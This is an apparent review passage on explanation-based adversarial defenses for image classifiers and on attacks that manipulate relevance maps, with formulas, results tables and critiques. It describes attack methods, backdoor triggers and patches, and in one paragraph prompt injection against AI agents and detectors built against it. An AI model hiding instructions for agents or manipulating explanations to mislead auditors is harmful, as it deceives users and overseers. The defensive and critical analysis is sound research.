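Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, tested their method under attack, but they used LIME instead of LRP. Their method labels a feature "spurious" if it meets at least one of three conditions: LIME gives it a large weight that a separate reference network does not support, the output is very sensitive to it, or its LIME weight changes a lot when the input changes slightly. During training, the method sets these features to zero in the input, penalises large gradients with respect to them, and adds adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. It then recomputes the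 LIME weights and repeats the cycle until the results settle.

The table shows a ResNet-18 network's accuracy under attack before and after this refinement. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Attack | Limit $\epsilon$ | Baseline | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
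| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fast gradient sign | 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fast gradient sign | 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |

These improvements are large, but the method includes adversarial training, which is known to produce similar improvements by itself. Wang and colleagues give no figures for a network given the same adversarial training without LIME, so LIME could account for most of the gain or almost none of it.

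They also attacked CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or weather effects. Under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.01, the refined network averaged 84.81% accuracy on these corrupted images, against 71.41% on the uncorrupted ones. The baseline also did better on the corrupted images, with 50.47% against 44.06%. These results are hard to explain because corruption normally makes images harder to classify. The two sets of figures may not come from comparable set-ups.

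Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the size of the change an attacker needs. They divide the network's margin (the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival) by the size of the gradient, after deleting the gradient's entries for the spurious features. But the derivation assumes only that these entries are small, yet treats them as zero. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so an attacker who may change all of them can combine many small effects. The derivation also replaces the network with a linear approximation. The bound may help explain why the training works, but it doesn't guarantee that smaller changes will fail.

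## Using relevance maps to detect attacks

Detection relies on wrong labels having unusual relevance maps. If an attack makes a network label a picture of a sandal as "shirt", the map for that label should look different from the maps for real shirts.

The detector doesn't have the original picture for comparison, so it can detect an attack only if the attack makes the relevance map noticeably different from normal maps. If an attack changed the label but left the map the same, any test of the map alone would give the same result before and after the attack. Heat and Blur, by contrast, needs the map to stay on the true object.

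Relevance maps often change under attack. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports Shapley values for radio signals under projected gradient descent with perturbation limits of 0, 0.025 and 0.1. As the limit rose, the values fell, and more of them turned from positive to negative.

A detector that also uses the predicted label can treat an image as suspicious when the label doesn't match the relevance map, for example when the map still traces a sandal but the label is "shirt". This could work even with z+ maps, which mostly trace the object, but a second image classifier might catch the same mismatch.

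### ExAD

*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines five explanation methods in one detector: LRP, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation is a gradient map that drops negative gradients at every ReLU. Pattern attribution resembles LRP but multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data. Its LRP maps use the z+ rule in every layer except the first. Vardhan and colleagues also tried the plain gradient but left it out because it did badly on validation images.

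ExAD uses a separate small detector network for each combination of class and explanation method. With ten classes and five methods, each of the three test datasets needs 50 detectors. When the classifier labels an image "shirt", ExAD computes a map for that label with each method and passes each map to the corresponding shirt detector. If any detector classifies its map as abnormal, ExAD treats the image as adversarial.

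Vardhan and colleagues built two versions. In one, each detector is a convolutional network trained on maps of both clean and adversarial images. The other uses autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on maps of clean images reconstructs normal maps well and unusual ones badly, so a large error flags a possible attack. This version needs no adversarial examples for training, so it does not depend on which attacks the defender knew about.

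Under the one-alarm rule, an attacker must make all five maps look normal, but false alarms also add up. Vardhan and colleagues set each autoencoder's threshold to flag at most 0.2% of clean validation images, so the five together should flag about 1% or less. On test images, the autoencoder version flagged between 0.62% and 0.85% of clean images, depending on the dataset, and the convolutional version flagged between 0.90% and 1.08%.

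The static tests used six attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothes) and CIFAR-10, with 100 adversarial examples per attack and dataset. Both versions detected every successful attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table gives their detection rates on CIFAR-10 and those of three detectors that do not use explanations. MagNet applies autoencoders to the images themselves, and LID measures how an image's neighbours are distributed around it. CW0, CW2 and CW∞ are versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack that respectively minimise the number of changed pixels, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change and the largest single change. BIM and MIM are closely related to projected gradient descent, and JSMA changes a few selected pixels.

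| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ExAD, convolutional | ExAD, autoencoder | MagNet | Feature squeezing | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW∞ | 99% | 100% | 84% | 98% | 90% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% | 97% |
| MIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| CW2 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 89% |
| CW0 | 98% | 100% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| JSMA | 100% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 92% |
| Clean images flagged | 0.95% | 0.82% | 4.25% | 4.81% | 5.36% |

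The comparison with MagNet comes closest to testing whether the maps help, because both methods use autoencoders. But ExAD has separate detectors for each class, while MagNet uses one detector for all of them, so some of ExAD's advantage may come from using the predicted label to choose a detector. A better control would train an autoencoder for each class on the images instead of the maps.

The test conditions were also fairly favourable to the detectors. Every attack aimed at the next class in the list, so on MNIST the detectors for "5" only had to catch disguised fours, which they could have done by recognising the outline of a four. The BIM and MIM attacks had a perturbation limit of 0.3, which is about ten times the common limit for colour photographs if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes that large may be easier to detect. Detecting 100 attacks out of 100 is also compatible with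 a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

ExAD was less effective against attacks missing from its training data. When Vardhan and colleagues left out CW∞ and CW0, the convolutional version detected 92% of each on CIFAR-10. When trained only on CW2, it detected 86% of MIM attacks on Fashion-MNIST and 87% of JSMA attacks on CIFAR-10. Overall detection also fell, to about 89% in the worst case, when the attack targeted one of the explanation methods as well as the classifier.

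### The spread of the scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, reduced the map to a single number. They computed it by the leave-one-out method, which sets one feature to zero and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the input without feature $i$. They noticed that the scores were more widely spread for adversarial images than for natural ones. Their basic detector measures the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. It ignores both the label and the position of the pixels, so it depends entirely on the attack changing the scores.

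Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. Low confidence may explain part of the effect. With two classes, a small change $\Delta$ in the difference between their scores changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p = 0.99$, so removing the same pixel can change the probability about 25 times as much in the first case. An attack that stops just across the decision boundary leaves the network unsure, which spreads out the pixel scores. A simple threshold on confidence might catch some of the same attacks, but it is not among the three detectors in their comparison.

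The basic detector does badly when the attacker makes the network confident in the wrong label, so Yang and colleagues also measured the spread for neurons in the middle layers, where they expected signs of uncertainty to remain. They combined these measurements using a logistic regression trained on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural images, and called this version ML-LOO.

With the threshold set to flag 10% of natural images, ML-LOO caught over 95% of the adversarial images from most attacks. At 1%, the results varied much more. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 86% with a ResNet classifier and 33% with a DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, it caught 33% with the ResNet and 7% with the DenseNet.

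The 7% came with an AUC of 0.958. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many clean images, so a detector can have a high AUC and still miss nearly every attack at the threshold used in practice.

ML-LOO was also uneven at detecting attacks it was not trained on. After training on Carlini–Wagner images, and with 10% of natural images wrongly flagged, it caught 99% of images from the boundary attack and from DeepFool, which also looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary. It caught only 65% for projected gradient descent and 37% for the fast gradient sign method. These two attacks work within a fixed limit on the size of the change and do not try to stop at the boundary, which fits the idea that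 ML-LOO partly detects low confidence.

### Attributions inside the network

Explanation methods can score neurons as well as pixels. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the neurons in the last layer before the output, with a separate value for each class. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 such neurons and ten classes, which gives a "signature" of 640 numbers per image. They then trained a small network to separate the signatures of clean and adversarial images.

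One example is a car image altered so that the classifier labels it a cat. Five rows stand out in the signatures of normal car images, but only two of them still stand out in the altered image's signature, which also contains part of a pattern common to cats. Fidel and colleagues suggest that these two rows belong to features that small changes can't easily disturb.

Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When they tested each attack with a detector trained only on the other attacks, the AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973. This is better evidence of transfer to new attacks than ML-LOO's, although the training data still included a wide range of related attacks. They left attacks designed against the detector to future work. *FeatureLens* (2025), which detects attacks from properties of the image, still lists unseen attacks as a weakness of detectors that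 use a model's internals.

It is unclear how much SHAP adds here. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations for each class. If the method explains that sum, before the softmax, the SHAP value of neuron $i$ for class $j$ is

$$w_{ij}\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight, $a_i$ the activation and $\bar{a}_i$ its average over a set of reference images. The 640 numbers would then be just the 64 activations, shifted and rescaled in ten different ways. Training the same detector on the activations themselves would show whether the explanation matters, but Fidel and colleagues do not report that test.

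### A detector that depended on its settings

AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability"), a 2018 method built for face recognition, detects attacks using human-understandable features without drawing a relevance map. It finds "witness" neurons, which respond to features such as the eyes or nose, then strengthens them and weakens the others. If the predicted identity changes, the original prediction probably did not rely on such features, and AmI raises an alarm.

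Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, retested AmI six years after Nicholas Carlini reported that it failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The results depended heavily on $\beta$, a setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the witness neurons. For one attack that adds a patch to the face, AmI detected 19% of adversarial images at the default $\beta$ of 60, and it matched the published 97% only when Ma and Ye set $\beta$ to 8. For other attacks, $\beta$ had to be between 8 and 19 to match the published figures, but a defender does not know in advance which attack to tune for.

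AmI's original test set contained no clean images, so it could not reveal false alarms. Judging by Ma and Ye's counts, these could be a serious problem. They produced 6,705 images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the face-recognition network still identified 5,385 correctly. With $\beta$ at 5, AmI flagged 4,948 of those 5,385, or 92%. At the default setting, it flagged 10 of 4,251. Ma and Ye classify such cases as false positives, though the images had been through a failed attack and were not strictly clean. They also report 100% detection with $\beta$ at 5 on the images that had defeated the default setting, but there were only three of these.

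The paper also reports that the operating system and the deep-learning software affected detection. This evidence is weak, since the paper lists only three or four adversarial images for each combination.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Most tests use similar numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, but attacks may be rare in real use. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and a detector flags 1% of clean inputs. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. Even if the detector catches all 100 attacks, it also raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each attack.

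In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}}.$$

If one input in 10,000 were an attack, ExAD's autoencoder version would raise about 82 false alarms on CIFAR-10 for each attack it caught. ML-LOO's hardest case was the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet. There it would raise about 1,400 false alarms per attack caught with its false-positive rate set to 1%, and about 1,100 with the rate set to 10%, where it caught 88% of the attacks.

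Other common measures have the same problem. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies an idea close to SHAP signatures to network traffic and reports F1 scores above 0.99 against projected gradient descent and DeepFool. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The share of correct alarms falls as attacks become rarer, so the same detector would score lower on a network with few attacks than in a test with many.

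A detector would have to flag only 0.01% of clean inputs to get one false alarm per true alarm at this attack rate. The standard test sets are too small to measure that reliably. ExAD's convolutional version flagged 89 of 9,915 clean MNIST images, and a detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would have flagged about one.

Vardhan and colleagues also counted false alarms only among clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. But their CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled about 15% of clean images, and a detector that looks for mismatches between map and label should flag many of these mistakes. If it flagged half of them, the alarm rate on clean images would rise from under 1% to about 8.5%. Some users would welcome a warning about any doubtful label, but they could not tell from it whether the system was under attack.

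The tolerable ratio of false alarms to true ones depends on the consequences of an alarm. Asking a customer to take another photograph is a minor inconvenience, but stopping a car in traffic can be dangerous. A detector is also more useful where attacks are common. If one input in 100 is an attack, a 1% false-alarm rate gives about one false alarm for each true one.

### Locating a patch or a trigger

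Some attackers put a conspicuous object into the scene instead of changing every pixel slightly. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a network give a particular label to almost any scene. A backdoor trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, works only on a network that an attacker has tampered with. Both have to outweigh the rest of the image, so a relevance map for the predicted class should highlight them.

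*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses a Grad-CAM map to find the suspicious region of an image, then tests whether that region changes the labels of other images. It computes the map for the predicted class and keeps the regions above 15% of the map's maximum. It also tries removing areas that matter for other plausible classes, to keep the real object out of the selection. It then pastes the remaining region onto clean test images and counts how many take on the suspicious label. Because a large region could change labels just by covering the object, SentiNet also pastes in random noise of the same shape. A malicious region should change many labels, while the noise should leave the network fairly confident.

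| Attack | Detected | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a face-recognition network | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Digital patch on ImageNet photographs | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two digital patches at once | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed patch in a video of a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Chou and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.22%. This average excludes the printed patch and counts the face network twice, once for each filler pattern they tried. They attribute the poor result on stop signs to the stop-sign network's coarse Grad-CAM map, which made the program copy unrelated parts of the image along with the sticker.

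SentiNet gives stronger evidence of an attack than an unusual relevance map does, because it tests whether pasting the suspect region onto other images changes their labels. But this only works for attacks that are confined to a small area and affect many different images. It doesn't work when the change is spread over a whole photograph and tailored to it, because there is no small region to cut out.

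*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) also locates triggers with Grad-CAM but does not flag suspicious images. It removes the most influential region from every image and fills the gap using a generative network trained on ordinary scenes. Doan and colleagues had in mind systems such as driverless cars, which cannot discard a suspicious image and wait for another.

In tests on four datasets, Februus reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images, since it may cut out part of the real object. The largest drop was on German road signs, from 96.78% to 95.13%. When the removed region was not filled in, accuracy fell by as much as 10%. Februus did less well against a backdoor that works only on certain people's faces, reducing its success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

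Researchers now use similar methods to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses a language model's attention weights to find the passages that contributed most to an agent's action. It notes that scores for single tokens are noisy and some tokens of a malicious instruction may get low weights. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays the agent's decision with the user's request masked or suspicious content removed, and compares how likely the same action is each time. This resembles leave-one-out with whole passages in place of pixels. The resulting scores can separate actions explained by the user's request from actions that depend on the suspicious content. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains a different kind of model, which combines predictions from random subsets of the input, and proves that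 the features it ranks highest must include some of those an attacker changed.

### Explaining a security classifier to a person

In many papers on explainable AI in security, the classifier detects the threat and the relevance map only helps an analyst understand its verdict. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), for example, uses SHAP to show that frequent server connection errors make an intrusion detector more likely to report a denial-of-service attack. The paper uses the same explanation method as the attribution fingerprints for network traffic, but it does not use the SHAP values to decide whether to raise an alarm.

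LRP has a similar role in detecting face morphs. A morph blends two people's faces so that both can pass a check against the same passport photograph. Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021), in *Focused LRP*, trained a network that missed 4.9% of morphs and flagged 2.6% of genuine photographs. A border officer who gets an alarm would want to know which parts of the face look wrong, especially because most alarms will be false if morphs are rare.

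Ordinary LRP often gave high relevance to parts of a morph that contained no visible flaws. Seibold and colleagues therefore developed Focused LRP, which starts the backward pass at an intermediate layer instead of the output. They chose the 49 neurons in that layer that best separated morphs from genuine faces and traced their activity back to the pixels. To test the maps, they replaced the most relevant pixels of a morph with pixels from one of the original photographs and measured how much the network's output changed. Focused LRP did better than ordinary LRP, but a gradient-based sensitivity map did better than both on average. Focused LRP was much better at highlighting visible flaws when the network's prediction was uncertain or wrong, which is when an officer most needs help.

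In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) found that 58% of the works they reviewed aimed to help the people who use a model. User studies were part of the evaluation in only 14% of cases, so there is little evidence about whether such explanations help analysts make better decisions.

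## Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

A prediction-preserving attack makes a small change to the input that alters the relevance map but not the prediction. This is possible because the map, like the prediction, depends on every pixel of the input. For example, the network might label both the original and the altered photograph "dog" with the same confidence, while the map for the altered one highlights the carpet.

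### Why anyone would attack the map

The classification is still correct after such an attack, so the attack harms whoever uses the map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) give the example of a clinician whose software correctly labels a tissue image malignant. If the clinician also uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy, a manipulated map could lead them to sample the wrong place.

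Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, add cases from lending. A model may be right to reject a loan application, but a false explanation would lead the applicant to fix the wrong problem. An attacker could also make a rejection appear to depend on race or religion when it did not, or hide that it did. An auditor who judges the model by its explanations would reach the wrong verdict in both cases. Vadillo and colleagues expect experts to notice an obviously wrong explanation map, so an attacker facing an expert would need an ambiguous one, such as one that highlights a second object in the picture. They did not test any of this on people.

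An attacker can also flood a detector such as ExAD with correctly labelled images whose maps look abnormal. Disturbing just one of ExAD's five maps is enough to raise an alarm. The false alarms might hide a real attack or lead the operator to switch the detector off. With Heat and Blur, if the map highlighted the background, the program would keep the background sharp and blur the object.

### The first attacks

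Ghorbani and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises the difference $D$ between two relevance maps,

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(R(x),\, R(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

and the predicted label must stay the same. They tried three versions of $D$. The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region the attacker has chosen. In one example, the targeted attack moved the highlight from a truck to the cloud above it. The search takes 300 small steps, much like projected gradient descent, and keeps the image with the largest change in the map among those that still have the original label.

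The main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, a small network called SqueezeNet, and three explanation methods: the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by the full allowance. With an allowance of 8 brightness steps, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after this noise alone. The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks changed the explanations far more, and integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

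The effect of random noise is smaller than it looks, because neighbouring pixels can swap ranks without visibly changing the map. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change best. The attacks substantially altered the overall shape of the maps and random noise did not, so the attacks' effect does not depend on the choice of measure.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the explanation methods are not broken. A gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, both before and after the attack. The network's sensitivity differs between the two nearly identical images as much as the maps do. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help the clinician, who wants to know about the tissue rather than the network's behaviour at one exact setting of the pixels.

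### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of the attacker's choice. Klaus-Robert Müller, who had helped to develop LRP, was among them. Their attack minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|R(x') - R^{t}\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x') - g(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $R^t$ the target map and $g$ the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second penalises any change in the outputs, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Starting from the original image, the attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the loss and clips them to valid brightness values. The loss does not limit how much the image changes, so Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards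 how similar the two images were.

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss, and for a gradient map this involves the second derivative of the network. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The optimiser would therefore get no information about which way to move. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation called softplus,

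$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which bends gradually and has a second derivative everywhere. A larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. At $z = 0$, where ReLU gives 0, softplus gives 0.069 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.0069 for $\beta = 100$. For most methods the search began at 10 and ended at 100, and the finished image then went through the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same substitution. Raising $\beta$ gradually brought no benefit for LRP, whose rules do not depend explicitly on the second derivative of the ReLU.

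In their main experiment, Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods using VGG-16 on ImageNet: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, pattern attribution and LRP. For each method, they altered 100 randomly chosen images, each with the map of another random image as the target. Every altered image kept its label, and the median change in the output vector was around one thousandth. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. For example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat, and another image received a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

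They obtained comparable results for the gradient map on three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. They also attacked LRP on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, but they show only two examples.

The LRP variant in these tests used the z+ rule in every layer except the first. ExAD and Heat and Blur use nearly the same variant. Its relevance maps hardly change when a different class is explained, but altering an image's pixels can make its map match that of a different image.

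In 2020, Brama and Grinshpoun nevertheless noted that Ghorbani and colleagues had tested their attack only on gradient-based methods, and left it to future research whether methods such as their own version of LRP were also vulnerable. They did not cite Dombrowski and colleagues, who had manipulated z+ maps the year before. The 2019 version of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper also mentions a successful attack on deep Taylor decomposition, the method behind Heat and Blur, in a smaller experiment with 100 images.

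These attacks alone don't defeat Heat and Blur, because they keep the correct label. To get a wrong label through the defence, an attacker would have to control both the label and the map at once.

### A kink in a small network

A small network shows how a map can change so much when the output hardly moves. Take

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and move from the input $(1.001, 1)$ to $(1, 1.001)$. Each input changes by 0.001.

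| | At (1.001, 1) | At (1, 1.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Output $y$ | 3.952 | 4.002 |
| Gradient | (−48, 52) | (2, 2) |
| LRP, basic rule | (−48.05, 52.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| LRP, z+ rule | (1.98, 1.98) | (2.00, 2.00) |

The output rises by about 1%, but under the basic rule $x_1$ goes from strong evidence against the class to mild evidence for it, and $x_2$ loses 96% of its relevance.

The second hidden neuron causes the jump. At the starting point it has the value 0.001, so it lowers the output by only 0.05. Its inputs, 1.001 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, almost cancel. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance of −0.05 in proportion to these contributions, so $x_1$ gets −50.05 and $x_2$ gets 50. After the move the neuron is inactive, and both of these large contributions to the explanation become zero.

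The epsilon rule would dampen the jump. The z+ rule avoids it completely in this network, because it drops the second neuron's branch.

### Why curvature matters

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect through the network's level surfaces. A level surface is the set of inputs that give the same output, like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, but if the surface bends sharply, the gradient changes direction.

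In the small network, the level surface for $y = 3.952$ is a line with a corner at $(0.988, 0.988)$. The gradient is $(-48, 52)$ on one side of the corner and $(2, 2)$ on the other, so its direction changes by about 88 degrees. An attacker starting from $(1.001, 1)$ would need to change each input by little more than 0.013 to get past the corner without changing the output. A large ReLU network has many such corners. Sarpong and Commey describe the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. This description is exact for a gradient map.

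To turn this into a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues considered a softplus network and the unit normal $n(x)$, which is the gradient divided by its length. For two points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same level surface, and under mild conditions, they prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the area, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

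The proof starts from the fact that the second derivative of softplus is at most proportional to $\beta$. The network's second derivatives are therefore at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. The curvature of a level surface equals, up to sign, the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so the curvature is bounded if the gradient never gets shorter than some positive number. Curvature is the rate at which the normal turns, so integrating this rate along the shortest path gives the bound.

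The path length $d$ matters because the attacker's limit applies to the straight-line distance between two images. On a strongly curved surface, two images can be close together in a straight line but far apart along the surface, which leaves room for a large change in the map. A possible defence is to compute the map with a smaller factor $\beta$, which smooths out the bends.

The theorem only limits how much the normal can turn, so it does not show that an attack must succeed. In a deep network, the product of many weight norms can make that limit too large to be useful. For an actual ReLU network, $\beta$ goes to infinity and the theorem gives no bound. The experiments provide the evidence that the maps can change so much.

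Ghorbani and colleagues had offered a related explanation based on the number of inputs. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They worked this out for a model with one neuron, $S = q(w^\top x)$, where $q$ is a smooth non-linear function. With $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the relative change in each feature's score is

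$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\, \frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and all its entries are equally large, $\|w\|_1$ is the square root of the number of inputs, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An $\epsilon$ of 0.031 then becomes about 12. In line with this, they found that the maps of small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than those of ImageNet photographs.

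The one-neuron model, however, leaves out the main effect, which is that relevance can move from one pixel to another while the output stays constant. This requires at least two neurons. With one neuron, the relative change is the same for every feature, so the whole map becomes brighter or dimmer and the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The model's output also changes in the same direction as the map.

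For larger networks, Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to compare the direction that changes the map fastest with the one that changes the prediction fastest. They report that the two can be perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so this is weak evidence of any special structure. But it means that an attacker can often disturb the map without moving the prediction towards a different label.

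### Why the z+ rule is not safe either

The z+ map is stable in the small network partly because of where the negative weight happens to be. The network also has only two inputs, so a small change to each can't add up to a large change in a hidden neuron, as it can with thousands of inputs.

Suppose an image has 20,000 pixels, all with the value 0.5. One hidden neuron takes the left half as input and another takes the right half, and the output is the sum of the two neurons. In each half, 5,000 pixels have a weight of 0.012 and the other 5,000 have a weight of −0.010. Each neuron then has the value $0.5 \times (60 - 50) = 5$, and the output is 10. The z+ rule assigns half of the relevance to each half of the image.

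The attacker changes every pixel by 0.031. In the left half, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. This lowers the left neuron by $0.031 \times (60 + 50) = 3.41$, to 1.59. The opposite change in the right half raises the right neuron to 8.41. The output is still exactly 10, but the right half now has 84% of the relevance.

| | Before | After |
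|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 10 |
| z+ score of a positive-weight pixel, left half | 0.00100 | 0.00032 |
| z+ score of a positive-weight pixel, right half | 0.00100 | 0.00168 |
| Basic-rule score of a positive-weight pixel, left half | 0.00600 | 0.00563 |
| Basic-rule score of a positive-weight pixel, right half | 0.00600 | 0.00637 |

No neuron switches on or off here, so the gradient is constant and the level surface is flat. A gradient map would not change, and the basic-rule scores of single pixels change by only about 6%. The z+ map changes most because the z+ rule leaves out negative weights when passing relevance down, while the neurons still use them to compute their values. A neuron's relevance depends on a small difference between two large sums (60 and 50 in the example), and the attacker can easily change that difference.

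An attacker has this opportunity at every layer of a deep network. Dombrowski and colleagues proved their bound only for gradient maps, but they hoped to extend it to methods such as LRP because smoothing the network also made LRP maps more robust. The two-halves example suggests that an account of z+ would also have to cover changes in the activations, which can redirect relevance even where there is no curvature.

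### Attacks without gradients

The attacks described so far require the network's weights, which the owner of a commercial system would normally keep secret. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) demonstrated an attack, AttaXAI, that needs only the network's outputs and the relevance map for each image it submits.

AttaXAI uses almost the same two-term loss but estimates its gradient by trial and error. At each round it creates $\lambda$ copies $z_k$ of the current image $x'$ with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and submits them all. The estimate is

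$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda \sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k - x').$$

Noise patterns that produce a high loss get a large weight in this sum, so moving the image in the opposite direction tends to lower the loss. This approach is one of a family of search methods called evolution strategies.

Tamam and colleagues gave the attack 50,000 queries per image and ran it on 100 pairs of images for each combination of network and explanation method. They used VGG-16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100, and VGG-16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. The five explanation methods were LRP, DeepLIFT, the gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. All altered images kept their labels. The gradient map was the easiest to copy, while the guided backpropagation map was the hardest to copy on VGG-16 and MobileNet. Their general formula for LRP covers both the basic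 rule and the z+ rule, so the results don't show which of the two is easier to manipulate.

The quality of the copies is harder to judge. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the mean squared error between the manipulated map and its target fell from $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ after 10,000 queries to $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ after 50,000. These errors are small partly because the scores themselves are small. If each map sums to one over 50,176 pixels, as in the experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues, the average score is 0.00002 and its square is $4 \times 10^{-10}$. The final mean squared error is about twice that, so the typical error would be larger than the average score. The main shapes may still match, since real maps concentrate their relevance on a few areas, and they do match in the printed examples. Tamam and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller error does not always make an attack more convincing.

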